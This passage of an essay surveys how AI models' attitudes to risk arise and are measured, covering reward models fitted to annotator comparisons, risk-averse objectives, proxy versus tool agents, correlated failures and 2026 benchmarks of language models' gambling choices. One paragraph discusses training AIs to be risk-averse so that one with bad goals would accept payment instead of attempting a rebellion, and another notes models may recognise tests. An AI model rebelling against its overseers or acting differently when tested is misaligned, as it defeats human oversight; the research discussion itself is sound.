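The formula treats disagreement as noise, as if all annotators had the same values and sometimes made mistakes. The modest good gets the same reward whether 90% of annotators always prefer it and 10% never do, or every annotator prefers it nine times out of ten.

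Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 what happens when the differences between annotators are real but hidden from the reward model. The standard method then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule under which an option's score depends on how often it beats the others. Suppose annotators have these rankings, and the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair:

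| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | safe option | 1% option | one-in-a-billion option |
| 40% | 1% option | one-in-a-billion option | safe option |

The safe option wins 60% of its comparisons. The 1% option wins 70%, because it beats the safe option 40% of the time and always beats the one-in-a-billion option. The 1% option therefore gets the highest reward, even though most annotators prefer the safe option to it. If the developer had left out the one-in-a-billion option, which nobody ranks first, the safe option would have received the highest reward.

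Their remedy is to estimate a range of rewards for each option instead of a single number. A wide range may mean that annotators disagree, and the AI can then avoid options that some of them rate very badly. This caution protects annotators in the minority, but it doesn't settle how cautious the AI should be when everyone has the same values and the outcome is uncertain.

A developer can make an AI more cautious by changing what it maximises. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, whereas a risk-sensitive objective might use the average of only the worst 5% of results. If reward is the number of lives saved, an AI with that objective would never give up a certain rescue for a 90% chance of saving 1,000 people, because nobody is saved in the worst 5% of cases. If the chance rises to 96%, all 1,000 people are saved in a fifth of those cases. The average is then 200 lives,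 so the AI would choose the gamble over a certain rescue of fewer than 200 people.

Combining a risk-sensitive objective with fitted rewards can make the AI doubly cautious. Suppose the modest good is saving one person for certain and the great good is a chance of saving 1,000. The table shows how likely the great good has to be before different choosers give up the certain rescue.

| What the chooser maximises | Chance of saving 1,000 needed |
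|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 0.1% |
| Lives saved, weighting a chance p by p² | 3.2% |
| Expected fitted reward | 48% |
| Fitted reward, weighting a chance p by p² | 69% |

A developer who wanted the caution in the second row could end up with the last row by mistake.

By 2025, researchers were trying to measure and adjust these attitudes to risk in language models. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) proposed a way to do both using utility models from economics and finance, and noted that how later training stages affect risk behaviour was still an open question. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) reported that tuning models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse. Fitted rewards could produce this result, but so could many other aspects of the training.

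An AI's situation can also change its attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that stop operating when their resources run out. An agent about to run out of money has little to lose from a desperate gamble, but its owner may have to pay for the damage. The same constraint can also make an agent more careful than its owner would like.

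Some researchers want AIs to be risk-averse for a different reason. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. If such an AI turned out to have bad goals, it might accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail. This caution applies to resources, so the AI needn't be cautious about saving lives.

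Developers can only afford to train this caution on small gambles. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for how well it carries over to astronomical stakes. Even in theory, an AI's choices on small gambles don't settle how it would choose when the prizes are much larger. An AI with a square-root utility for money and an AI with a low enough ceiling on its utility would both take the $40, but only the first is a fanatic. It would give up the $40 for a one-in-a-million chance of anything over $40 trillion.

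### Mirroring the user or setting limits

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of how an AI agent's attitude to risk could relate to its user's.

A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk as closely as possible. This suits an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in her name, because other people will treat its decisions as hers. She can also predict its decisions from what she would do herself.

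An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good results. Its developer sets or at least limits its attitude to risk, and the user chooses from a menu, where she can predict what each tool will do from its published track record. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to the retirement portfolios offered by the brokerage firm Charles Schwab. In Schwab's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grows to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. Customers can compare the risks without doing any decision theory. No portfolio consists entirely of stocks or entirely of bonds.

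There are many designs in between, such as a proxy that copies its user except where her attitude is unreasonable. Such limits matter even for cautious users. If a self-driving car copied the caution of someone who hates being late, it might go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to make sure she reached her meeting on time, endangering everyone else on the road.

A developer who doesn't know a user's attitude to risk also has to choose a default. Buchak argues for the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off without them, but can fix them without asking, even if that makes everyone late.

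Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts only the harm of exposing people to a loss and ignores the harm of depriving them of a chance of something better. A client whose adviser is too careful may also have a complaint. Assuming that losses matter more is already risk-averse. The objection seems even stronger when the risks fall on different people. An AI that takes the safe option by default is cautious on behalf of the one person it saves, but it deprives the other 1,000 people of their only chance of rescue.

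### How to ask people about risk

A proxy needs good information about its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three kinds of data, each of which suits a different way of training or instructing an AI:

- observed behaviour, which an AI can learn to imitate
- people's descriptions of themselves, which can go into its instructions
- choices between hypothetical gambles, which can be used to fit a reward model.

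They consider actual behaviour a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, and general self-descriptions more reliable than choices between lotteries. So they have the least trust in hypothetical choices between lotteries, which are the data that best suit a reward model.

Their doubts come partly from an experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Participants made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who maximises expected winnings picks the safer lottery four times and then switches. Depending on the version, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse.

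Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they would really receive the money. Raising the stakes also made them more cautious, but only when the money was real. Tversky and Kahneman, who paid their students a flat fee, had thought that real payments made little difference. If Holt and Laury are right, an AI trained on hypothetical choices will take more risks than its users would, especially when a lot is at stake.

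People are also more risk-averse when selling lottery tickets than when buying them, and Ann may come out as more cautious than Bob on one measure but less cautious on another. No theory of choice under risk fits everyone, and different theories may fit the same person in different settings.

The economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 people in Germany how willing they were to take risks, and the answers gave a fairly reliable picture of their general attitude to risk. So did facts such as whether they smoked and how many traffic offences they had committed, which also predicted how they behaved in experiments with real payoffs. A single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes to risk across areas of life such as health, driving and money.

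Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five classes. A travel assistant would get a user to the airport six hours before an international flight if they answered 0 or 1, three hours before if they answered near the middle of the scale, and one hour before if they answered 9 or 10. The assistant could then adjust to what the user does, but it wouldn't apply what it learned about flights to decisions about the user's health. They predict that matching people to ready-made classes may work better than learning each person's attitude from scratch, which favours the tool model.

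This seems sensible for booking flights, though they haven't tested the scheme. The scheme is much less informative about the three options. An AI can't infer from an answer of 3 out of 10 how large a chance of saving 1,000 strangers would justify letting one person die, and hardly anyone has a track record of such choices.

### Caution for one user and for a thousand

Even perfect information about users wouldn't settle whose attitude to risk the AI should adopt. In the 2022 chapter *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma calls the question of whom an AI acts for the "moral proxy problem". The AI might act for the individual user, who faces one choice at a time, or for a developer or regulator, who decides how thousands of copies will choose.

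In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second saves more people in expectation, 1.5 rather than 1, but she thinks many people would choose the first, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

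Suppose a developer has to make 100 independent choices of this kind using a single rule. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that a developer who still chose the certain rescue would be unreasonably cautious.

Her other main case involves a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. But over 100,000 independent choices like this, always staying kills 300 people on average, while always changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

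The number of choices the developer needs to control depends on the odds. Thoma also considers a version of the rescue with only a 34% chance of saving three people, so the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 cases, the gamble has a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the certain rescue would. Only after about 27,000 cases is it 99% likely to save more. With 1,000 choices, Thoma's argument supports the 1% option but, like the long-run argument, does not support the one-in-a-billion option.

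Users can sometimes see that a common rule would make them better off. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a shorter account of Thoma's argument, gives the example of self-driving cars, which affect each other on the road, so a developer can look for the set of driving styles that is safest for everyone. But the rescues are independent, so a common rule doesn't improve the odds in any single case, and a risk-averse user has no reason of her own to agree to it.

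Thoma finds problems with both approaches. If every AI follows its user's caution, more people will almost certainly die. If developers impose risk neutrality, they take over decisions on which reasonable people disagree, and a user may have to live with a death that she would have prevented. Sharing responsibility also becomes harder. It seems unfair to blame a developer for the extra deaths that users' caution causes, or a user for a gamble that made sense only because it was one of thousands.

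She doesn't claim that one side is always right. The developer's view seems stronger for rescue centres and self-driving cars, because most of the people at risk are not users. An AI that invests one person's savings has a better reason to follow that person's caution.

### When every copy fails together

Thoma's argument for risk neutrality assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful when thousands of agents run the same software. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often correlated, and mention the sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading. They also expect a few companies and models to dominate at first, so a few systems could make decisions that millions of people used to make separately.

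Suppose the 100 rescue attempts all rely on one program for finding survivors, and the program has a 10% chance of having a fault that makes every attempt fail. Otherwise, each attempt succeeds with probability 5/9, so each attempt's overall chance of success is still 50%. The table compares this case with independent attempts and with attempts that all succeed or fail together. The last column gives the certainty equivalent for a planner who uses Buchak's theory with r(p) = p².

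| How the attempts are related | Average number saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 150 | 0.04% | 142 |
| 10% chance of a shared fault | 150 | 10% | 128 |
| All succeed or fail together | 150 | 50% | 75 |

Choosing the certain rescue every time saves 100 people, so this planner takes the gamble in the first two rows and refuses it in the third. She would also refuse it if the chance of a shared fault were above about 31%.

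More cases don't solve the problem. If each pair of attempts has a correlation of ρ, and the number saved in one attempt has a standard deviation of σ, the average over n attempts has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

With independent attempts, ρ is zero and the standard deviation of the average number of lives saved per attempt shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the shared-fault case, σ is 1.5 and ρ is 1/9, so this standard deviation never falls below 0.5, and even a developer with a million cases would have a 10% chance of saving nobody.

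Correlation therefore removes the near certainty of a better result, which was Thoma's reason for making the AI risk-neutral, but it doesn't affect the argument from the volcano case. If nobody knows who will be in which accident, gambling raises each person's chance of survival from 1/4 to 3/8, with or without a shared fault. So a planner who goes by each person's prospects, as in Harsanyi's theorem, should still gamble.

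But a shared fault can also do more harm than the same number of separate failures. When one town's rescue team fails, a team from the next town may help. If the same fault stops every team on the same day, people die whom a neighbouring team would have saved. A developer should count those deaths even if the AI is risk-neutral.

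## How current language models choose

Tests of recent language models suggest that, when the odds are stated, many of them work out each option's average payoff and choose the higher one. Fitting rewards to people's comparisons could instead leave an AI far more cautious or far bolder than anyone intended.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports one of the broadest tests, which measured the certainty equivalents of nine models from eight companies. In the basic version, a model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and one of eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens are an invented currency with no value outside the game. The researchers gave the model each choice 50 times and fitted a curve to how often it took the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount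 at which the curve reaches half.

The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but the paper counts a score of 9.49 as exactly risk-neutral, probably because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens. A model that gambles when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when offered 10 has a switching point of about 9.5.

Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less steady among the smaller models. The smallest GPT-5.4 model was still at 7.06, and the mid-sized GPT-4.1 model was slightly risk-seeking at 10.02. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within about half a token of risk neutrality.

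### Steadier answers

The newer models also gave steadier answers. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the question in dozens of ways, including as a legal notice and a drill sergeant's orders, and added irrelevant remarks such as the day of the week. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their answers. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, changed its answers more. Its certainty equivalent moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time.

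Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models. When the researchers repeated the same question, the spread was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and below 0.04 for the other three. One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 substantially more stable than the others, but this must be a slip, because the table beside it reports spread, and a larger spread means less stability.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that models became steadier because they increasingly calculate expected value, which gives the same answer whatever the question's wording. In support of this, the older OpenAI models came closer to neutrality when they could reason before answering.

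But the older models often calculated the expected value and then gave more weight to the details of the story, so their caution wasn't mainly a failure of arithmetic. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and examined 13,538 answers that went against expected value, mostly in realistic scenarios. All but three of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and the figure was rarely wrong. Among GPT's answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% in the older model to 93% in the newer one. A model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice, so this evidence is only suggestive.

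A model can also choose consistently without maximising anything. In scenarios where a low result triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing, models were cautious and gave nearly the same answer each time. Their answers varied much more when the low result was just a smaller number and the scenario didn't say how much that mattered.

### Larger sums and other people

Risk neutrality about 20 tokens doesn't extend to large amounts of money. Mikaelson and colleagues offered six models gambles with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times an average amount, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far below the average a guaranteed sum could fall before the model preferred the gamble.

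| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Sure sum as good as the $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0 | about 8% | $9.2 million |

The other two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of neutrality at every scale. The question stated the gamble's expected value, so a failure to calculate it doesn't explain the caution of the four models in the table. They may have learned the pattern from people, who also become more cautious as real stakes rise, or acquired it in later training. Either way, someone who tested one of these four models with $1,000 would misjudge how it would handle a pension fund.

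Some models are also more careful with other people's winnings. In another version of the token game, the model chose for itself, for a person or for another AI. When it chose for someone else, it had to estimate what they would prefer. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on whom they were choosing for. The table gives their certainty equivalents in tokens, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

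| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Most people are somewhat risk-averse, so the lower figures in the middle column may be fair guesses about an unknown person, and a proxy agent needs such guesses.

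When the researchers said that each of the person's tokens was worth $10, Gemini became more cautious by a further 0.67 tokens. Other versions linked the tokens to computing power, or to how strongly developers would steer an AI towards helpful behaviour. Nearly every reliable shift was towards the sure amount, though GPT-5.6 Sol again didn't shift. None of these payoffs was real, and nobody knows whether the models treated them as real.

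### Claude Opus 5 as the exception

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. Most models were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13, meaning it would accept a sure result more than 20% below the gamble's average.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly cautious in one scenario, where the manager of a teachers' pension fund can choose a guaranteed annual return for ten years or an even chance of earning 12% or 2% a year over the same period. The benchmark treats a guaranteed 7% as the neutral point because it is the average of the two rates. But because returns compound, the gamble turns $1 into about $2.16 on average, as a steady return of 8% would. The scores therefore understate how cautious the models were in terms of money.

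Opus 5 argued that a shortfall would hurt pensioners and taxpayers more than a surplus would help them. This is Daniel Bernoulli's point that extra money is worth less to people the more they have, so the argument doesn't show an aversion to risk itself.

The same problem is clearer in a scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without human review. The risky framework allows either 80 or 10 decisions in every 100, with equal probability, for an average of 45. In one reply, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over this gamble and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol compared the average of 45 with a guaranteed 34 and took the gamble. If a model doesn't consider more autonomy better, turning down the gamble doesn't show its attitude to risk. The benchmark still records that choice as strong risk aversion, and Mikaelson and colleagues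 acknowledge that they haven't separated attitudes to risk from the value of the goods.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 often gave no answer because a safety filter blocked the call without giving a reason. This happened on every call in some tests where the model had to choose for itself, and on 69% of calls in one where it chose for a person. A refusal isn't a choice of the sure amount, though the paper describes the refusals as more extreme risk aversion. The refusals also depended on the wording. In the autonomy scenario, the filter blocked 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

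### Bids for the St Petersburg gamble

The St Petersburg gamble has an infinite expected value, so a model that maximises expected value whatever the odds should be willing to pay any finite sum to play it. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play, with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. With output randomness at its minimum, 25 models named a finite sum, and the median bid was $20. With more randomness, 26 did, and the median was $10. People also bid low, so the models seemed to be cautious in the way people are.

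A variant of the game made this explanation much less likely. It stopped after 20 tosses, which reduces the expected value to $21. Nearly all the models bid exactly $21, 25 of them when sampled with minimal randomness and 26 with more. The shortened game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less. Since the median bid for the original was $10, at least a dozen models must have offered more for the worse game. Nobody with a consistent attitude to risk, cautious or bold, would do that.

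In another variant, each model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at the same price, so it could afford at most $100 a game. About half of the models bid the full $100. A player who paid this price would lose money more than 98% of the time, because a hundred games rarely pay back anything close to $10,000.

Daniel Bernoulli's explanation of low bids doesn't fit most of the models either. It predicts that a richer player will bid somewhat more. When Huang and colleagues told the models that they had either $100 or $10,000, only 5 of the 28 did so. Another 13 bid close to everything they had, and the remaining 10 responded weakly or inconsistently to wealth. Telling the models that they were a farm worker, a nurse or a computing manager mostly had weak or erratic effects too.

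Many models seem to give a small, sensible-looking number when the calculation gives infinity, but the calculated number or the largest permitted one when either exists. They may have picked up the small bids from the many discussions of this puzzle. Huang and colleagues can't confirm this because they studied only the answers. They also relied on earlier research to judge which responses were human-like, and didn't give people the same questions.

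Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the question made some answers more human-like but left about two thirds of the response patterns unchanged. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also had mixed effects. In three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, it lowered the bids in 25 of 48 before-and-after comparisons but made the response pattern more human-like in only 10 of 42.

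### Two kinds of training

Ouyang and colleagues studied 50 models and found that tuning models to behave well makes them more cautious, which fits the lower bids after tuning. The newest models have had plenty of such tuning, yet they are close to risk-neutral, probably because training in mathematical reasoning has the opposite effect.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose much as an expected value maximiser would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1 for the leading ones. The leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their answers changed with the order of the options and with whether the question was framed in terms of gains or losses.

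Neither group closely resembled the human participants. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42. People's choices correlated only weakly with expected value (0.14), probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

Some of the models have openly available versions that differ mainly in their training, which helps identify the cause. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B was in the conversational group, while its mathematical version was in the reasoning group. Ge and colleagues found the same split in other pairs and concluded that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference.

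When given a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of the stated odds, every leading model moved away from choosing by expected value, the conversational models dramatically and the reasoning models moderately.

The risk neutrality of reasoning models is easy to disturb. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Qwen3 model with reasoning on followed expected value closely and gave stated probabilities roughly their true weight. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds, and when prompted to act angry, it took gambles with a lower expected value than the sure amount. The model also preferred known even odds to unknown odds with the same expected value, and the odds of most real long shots are unknown.

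### Choices, prices and actions

Even without emotional prompts, a model's measured attitude to risk depends on how the question is asked. In a 2026 experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each model saw pairs of gambles, one with better odds and the other with a bigger prize. In separate sessions, it chose between them and named a selling price for each. The models often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people did in experiments in the 1970s.

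Choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Most of the disagreement was in this direction, so it wasn't just noise. Some pairs had nearly equal expected values, so a reversal would lose little, but an agent that sets prices in one step and makes choices in another could still undermine its own decisions. The result also makes studies harder to compare, because Mikaelson and colleagues inferred attitudes from choices, while Huang and colleagues asked for prices.

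Tasks closer to real work give some evidence that models differ consistently in their willingness to take risks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on flying a simulated drone, sorting emergency patients and allocating investments. Participants first rated the danger and then chose how boldly to act, so the researchers could distinguish a model that overlooked a danger from one that accepted it. Five of the six models kept nearly the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. In a separate experiment, models playing poker against each other also differed consistently in how often they entered a hand and raised the stakes.

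The choices in Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark are simulated. They cite research in which models' stated preferences did not correlate strongly with what the models did as agents, and they note that models can sometimes recognise a test. The benchmark doesn't establish whether a model that turns down a gamble over tokens would also turn down a risky shortcut while carrying out a task.

### Even odds and tiny probabilities

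A model's preferences between gambles at even odds provide almost no evidence about how it would treat long shots. A model that ignored every chance below one in a million would answer all of the benchmark's questions exactly as an expected value maximiser would. If a model followed Buchak's theory, its answers would show how much weight it gives to an even chance, but not how much it gives to a one-in-a-billion chance.

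The growing caution about large sums doesn't settle the matter either. Consider two choosers with different utilities for winning x dollars:

- ln(x + 6,000,000), which has no ceiling
- x / (x + 21,000,000), which never exceeds 1.

Both choosers are practically risk-neutral when the average prize is $10, and both would accept a guaranteed amount about 8% below the average when it is $10 million. Either function would therefore match GPT-5.6 Sol at both ends of the range. But the first chooser is a fanatic and would give up a certain $1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of about $10⁷⁹, while the second would keep the $1 at those odds, however large the prize.

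The St Petersburg bids come closer to testing small probabilities. Someone who stakes $10,000 on a single game has only a 1-in-8,192 chance of winning it back. Nearly half the models bid close to everything they had, as an expected value maximiser would. But the question had just mentioned $10,000, and models that give the largest permitted number on other questions may have done so here.

None of these experiments compares a certain rescue with a tiny chance of saving a vast number of people. A short search of research papers found no direct test of this choice, though one may exist. The nearest scenario in the Rethink Priorities benchmark involves two treatments for a neurological disease. One gives patients 8.5 more years of life on average, while the second gives half of them 15 years and the rest 2. With thousands of patients, both treatments add almost the same total number of years,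 so the choice is mainly about how to divide a known total. A direct test could offer a certain rescue against ever smaller chances of saving ever more people, and check whether there is a probability at which the model chooses the certain rescue no matter how many lives the gamble could save.
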